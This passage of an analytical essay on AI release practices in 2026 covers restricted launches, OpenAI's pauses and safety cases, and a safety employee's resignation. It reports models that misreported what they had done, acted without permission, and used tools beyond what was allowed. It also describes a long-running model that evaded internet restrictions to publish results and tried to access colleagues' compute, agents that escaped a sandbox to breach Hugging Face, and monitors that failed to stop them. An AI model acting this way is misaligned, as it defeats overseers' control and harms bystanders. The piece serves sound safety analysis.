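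ChatGPT changed what other companies could expect from a release. Earlier systems such as Microsoft's Tay and Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica had embarrassed their makers, which gave executives an argument for waiting. After ChatGPT, executives who wanted to launch could cite its tens of millions of users and the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested in OpenAI in January 2023. Character.AI had opened to the public before ChatGPT but had not caused a similar reaction at Google.

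OpenAI's launch brought mass-market chatbots forward, probably by months, and made rivals less patient. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, as some of its staff wanted, the first chatbot to reach a mass public might have been more capable and tested for much longer. Microsoft or another company might instead have launched first, with less preparation.

### The restrictions of 2026

Developers never entirely gave up limited release. In March 2024, for example, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording, because of the risk of misuse. What changed in 2026 was that several developers restricted their most capable general models:

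| Date in 2026 | Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Gave access only to selected partners |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Began with selected organisations and kept the full cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Confirmed that it would not release the model as planned |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Restricted access at first |

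According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It still published a 244-page system card for the model. It also gave chosen technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had models with similar abilities.

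This decision resembles the one Anthropic made about Claude in 2022, but this time the company made it in public. Other developers and governments could see what Anthropic was withholding and why, which made the decision a much clearer signal.

The restriction did not apply to the whole family of models for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and began a suspension on 12 June, according to Willison (2026). By then the American government was also involved in decisions about access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government for repeatedly changing its position, which made it harder for companies and investors to know what to expect. In 2022 developers had mostly decided for themselves who could use a model, but this was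 no longer entirely true for the most dangerous models.

OpenAI restricted what most people could do with GPT-6 Astra more than it restricted who could use it. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, but when OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, it said the model would reach ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers "over the coming days". ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users that autumn. Even if many of them were on other subscription plans, Astra was due to reach tens of millions of people in far less time than ChatGPT took in 2022.

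This division makes sense if the main danger is that a few people will use a model to attack others, because refusals and identity checks can keep one function from them while everyone else uses the rest of the model. The division does much less about harms that come from ordinary conversation, such as dependence.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld the whole model. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, since it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It would also continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised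 behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

OpenAI gave up less by cancelling than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a very capable model, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If such decisions do become routine, that will matter more than a single cancellation, because a company with a working standard should sometimes find that a model fails it.

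### Slower releases, by the developers' own choice

OpenAI had started to slow down in August, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new controls on its research. For two weeks, the company stopped one kind of training on models intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the stricter security standards caused "significant costs and delays" and that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

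On 18 November OpenAI presented this slower pace as policy. It said it now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It acknowledged that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to find its faults, but its developers now have to make the case for a system's safety before release.

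OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, names four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could make it harder for OpenAI to quietly overrule a warning, as Google reportedly did with Bard.

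In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, the pauses and extra monitoring are stronger signals than a promise, because OpenAI has already made sacrifices for them. They do not yet prove a lasting norm, because OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

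Restraint has also been uneven. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's continued push, although by mid-September Mark Zuckerberg was saying that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's decision by releasing no new model in its two most capable lines until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He thought Anthropic could wait because it was ahead. His exception follows the same logic Anthropic used in 2022, when it waited only until someone else had released a chatbot.

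A shared standard could remove some of that pressure, because a developer would not lose customers by meeting a standard that its competitors also had to meet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In a policy paper, OpenAI has also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop. A voluntary body can publish rules and criticise companies that break them, but it cannot stop a company that has decided, as Google's leaders did in early 2023, that it can't wait any longer.

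## Does learning by release work for more dangerous systems?

Learning by release is a poor method when the first serious failure may be irreversible. Developers can still learn a lot by giving a dangerous model to a few closely watched users, as OpenAI did in 2026 with a model that could work on its own for long periods. But in the same year, models that the public could not use broke into other organisations' computers, so even a small trial can harm people outside it.

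### Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had just left the company's safety team. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

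Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", an approach the company calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

His claim about periodic failures is almost true by definition, because a developer can't learn from failures without having some. Few people would object if the failures stayed small, so the argument depends mostly on his claim about their scale and on whether some would be permanent.

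Robinson made his conclusion conditional on a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, Christiano had warned of a real risk that rapid progress would very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over," Robinson wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He argued that a severe enough failure might leave no chance to try again, so developers would have to get such systems nearly right the first time. Someone who thinks Christiano is wrong could accept Robinson's description of OpenAI and still reject his conclusion.

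Robinson's job put him in a good position to judge how carefully OpenAI prepared its launches, but it gave him less special knowledge of how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody has measured. Some readers questioned his motives. ifanr describes calls for people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Others replied that being rich enough to speak freely does not make someone's claims false.

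OpenAI told Reuters that it was keeping its models' abilities within what it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company could cite GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it had just cancelled, as an example of holding back a model.

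This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it only partly answers the objection to its method. OpenAI made its longest pauses that summer and autumn after its agents had already done something wrong. In November it moved some way towards Robinson's position by requiring a structured argument that a system is safe before using it.

### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

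In July, OpenAI gave its best recent example of learning from use in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had built a general-purpose model to work unsupervised on open-ended problems for very long periods. In May it had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. It let a limited group inside the company use the model and monitored what happened.

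The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one task, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on the company's internal chat service, but the model found conflicting instructions in the task's public materials and followed those instead. It got past the restrictions on its internet access to publish the results.

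OpenAI paused access and made four main changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it.
4. It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

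OpenAI concluded that this experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence that tests before use are not enough, and that a developer can learn from failures without exposing the public to them. But OpenAI learned this from a small group inside the company. The procedure resembles the release of GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to a limited private beta in 2020 before widening access. The experience does not support opening a product to everyone on the first day, because the fourth condition for learning by release is that the developer could not have learned the same thing from fewer people.

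The account is also limited evidence about the repair, because OpenAI did not give failure rates from before and after the changes and decided for itself which failures were minor. One failure it called low-severity was an unsuccessful attempt, made without a good reason, to access other employees' computing resources.

A small trial can also have lasting effects outside it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited them. Nobody was hurt, and the contestants probably benefited. But if the model had published private medical records, withdrawing them would also have come too late.

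### Bystanders

A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. During a test of hacking ability, its models had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public had no access to the model versions involved in either incident.

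OpenAI could have protected almost everyone from ChatGPT's mistakes in 2022 by keeping it private. At the time, ChatGPT could do little except write replies, so it could harm non-users only through what users did with those replies. An agent that can run programs and reach the internet can harm people whom no user meant to involve, so the number of users no longer shows how many people are at risk.

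Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people "who weren't even passengers". ChatGPT's first users had at least chosen to try something labelled a research preview, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

A model can be more dangerous inside a company than after its release. Testers often use a version without the public version's safeguards to find out what a model can do. Transformer reports that the models in the Hugging Face test lacked such guardrails. An employee could misuse such a version, or an outsider could steal it. Developers also use unreleased models to write and check the code for later ones, so a fault in one model could affect the next before anyone outside the company knew the first existed. Transformer warns that a model could distort research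 results in ways that staff would struggle to notice. This is mostly a worry about the future, but it would make a developer's own evidence less reliable when the developer needed it to decide what was safe.

Outsiders have trouble seeing any of this. According to Transformer, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that the long-running model had published its results. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but they can file these reports privately, and the law sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. When Transformer described the system in July, SB 53 was the only one of three American state laws on the subject in force, and a single adviser in California's emergency services office had the job of reviewing the reports. An Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors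 will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold as saying that the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted as an incident that developers had to report under any of the three laws. So the second condition for learning by release, that someone able to act can see the failures, is hard to meet for internal deployment. OpenAI did act on the long-running model when no law required it to, even though this somewhat hindered its own research. But outsiders had to rely on the company to notice the problem, stop, and eventually tell them.

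Holding back a release still protects the people who would have used the model, and it leaves far fewer copies to shut down if something goes wrong. But it does not protect bystanders from the testing. If a model can attack other computers, deciding to connect it to anything outside the laboratory now matters in some of the ways that deciding to release a model used to. The developer needs working safeguards before it starts the test.

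### When waiting for failures stops paying

Learning by release can suit a chatbot but be reckless for a more powerful system, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer can either release a model immediately and fix what goes wrong, or first take precautions that halve the chance of a failure. The precautions delay a useful product, so the public loses 10,000 units of benefit, where one unit is worth a day of one person's time.

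| | Frequent small failure | Rare irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per release without precautions | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm if it happens | 1,000 units | 100 million units |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | 1,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Expected harm that precautions avoid | 500 units | 50,000 units |
| Cost of precautions | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Cheaper choice | Release and repair | Take precautions |

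The rare failure has 100 times the expected harm of the frequent one, although 999 releases out of 1,000 go well. In general, precautions pay for themselves when

r × p × H > C

where r is the share of the risk that they remove, p is the chance of failure, H is the harm and C is the cost of the precautions. For the irreversible failure, they are worth taking whenever p is above 1 in 5,000. If a more capable model could do ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 1 in 50,000. Robinson's point about scale matters here, because precautions that were wasteful for a weak model can become worthwhile for a strong one even if it is no more likely to fail.

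The difference is larger once we count the value of learning, which the table leaves out. If the developer fixes the small failure after it first appears, 20 releases will cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 20,000. An irreversible catastrophe does all its harm the first time, and there may be no later release in which to apply the lesson.

A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that every launch carries the same independent risk. Twelve launches without a catastrophe, the number that Robinson oversaw, would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 22% per launch. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 such launches. The record is even less informative if newer models are more dangerous than older ones.

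The calculation cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows the chance of an irreversible failure. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the precautions would avoid only 50 units of expected harm and would not be worth taking. The precautions might also fail to halve the risk if a less careful rival released a similar model anyway. So someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can accept the arithmetic and still prefer to release models and fix problems afterward.

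Smaller failures can help with the estimate. The Hugging Face incident was serious, but OpenAI and other developers could still respond to it, and it gave them reason to think their test environments were less secure than they had believed. This is the strongest argument for continuing to learn by trial and error with stronger systems. The argument holds only if recoverable failures come before unrecoverable ones, and if developers make large enough changes after the early failures.

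### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one person's mistake does not lead to a disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). According to ifanr, he wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of managing risk in financial systems. If that is typical of the company, hiring people with this experience would be an easy first step.

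Redundancy makes a system safer because every barrier must fail before the system does. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in 1,000. Independence is harder to assume with a capable agent because, unlike a reactor's cooling pump, it can search for weaknesses in the barriers. OpenAI's long-running model did search for ways around its restrictions, and a single method might get it past several barriers.

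Robinson also cited a later incident in which a model in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system, a second layer of protection, helped by alerting staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. A nuclear engineer would probably ask how often anyone had tested the shutdown.

Nuclear power and aviation also learned by trial and error, as defenders of OpenAI could point out. Many of those industries' safety rules came from disasters that killed thousands of people in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can change their other planes. Robinson's proposal would let AI companies use what those industries learned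 without first having comparable disasters of their own.

But methods borrowed from other industries are unlikely to be enough. Engineers understand a reactor's physics well enough to say which temperatures and pressures are safe. AI researchers do not yet have a complete definition of alignment, which roughly means that a system acts in line with human intentions, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Before companies build significantly more capable systems, Robinson therefore also wants new science, which no other industry can supply, to ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. This would be hard to turn into a rule, because developers would have to agree on what counts as significantly more capable and how much evidence is enough.

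### Have lessons from chatbots helped with agents?

The argument for learning by release depends on lessons from weak systems carrying over to stronger ones. The move from chatbots to agents is the best available test of whether they do, and the evidence is mixed.

Some safeguards from earlier models worked poorly on the long-running model. OpenAI explained that many safety controls for AI assistants were designed to check one action at a time and either block it or ask the user to approve it. The long-running model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved. Years of experience with earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for this, partly because those models gave up sooner.

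Complaints from users about agents are also less useful. A chatbot user reads the whole answer, even if she cannot tell whether it is right, but someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may see only the finished result and be happy with it, without knowing what the agent did to get it. OpenAI therefore had to give its own staff better ways to inspect long tasks.

The general procedure has carried over better. OpenAI watched a small group of users, turned the failures it saw into tests and replayed past situations to check its fixes, much as it had learned to do with chatbots. It reported that models that improved on tests derived from real incidents also behaved more safely in use. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning by release can work for agents, but it comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures, and it concerns failures after which OpenAI could try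 again.

Microsoft and OpenAI had both found that their chatbots could become less reliable in long conversations, which was a warning about long tasks. The long-running model also became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Its persistence in getting round restrictions was a different problem, but developers could have caught more of both by examining whole sessions instead of single replies or actions. OpenAI began monitoring the long-running model this way only after it had got past its existing controls.
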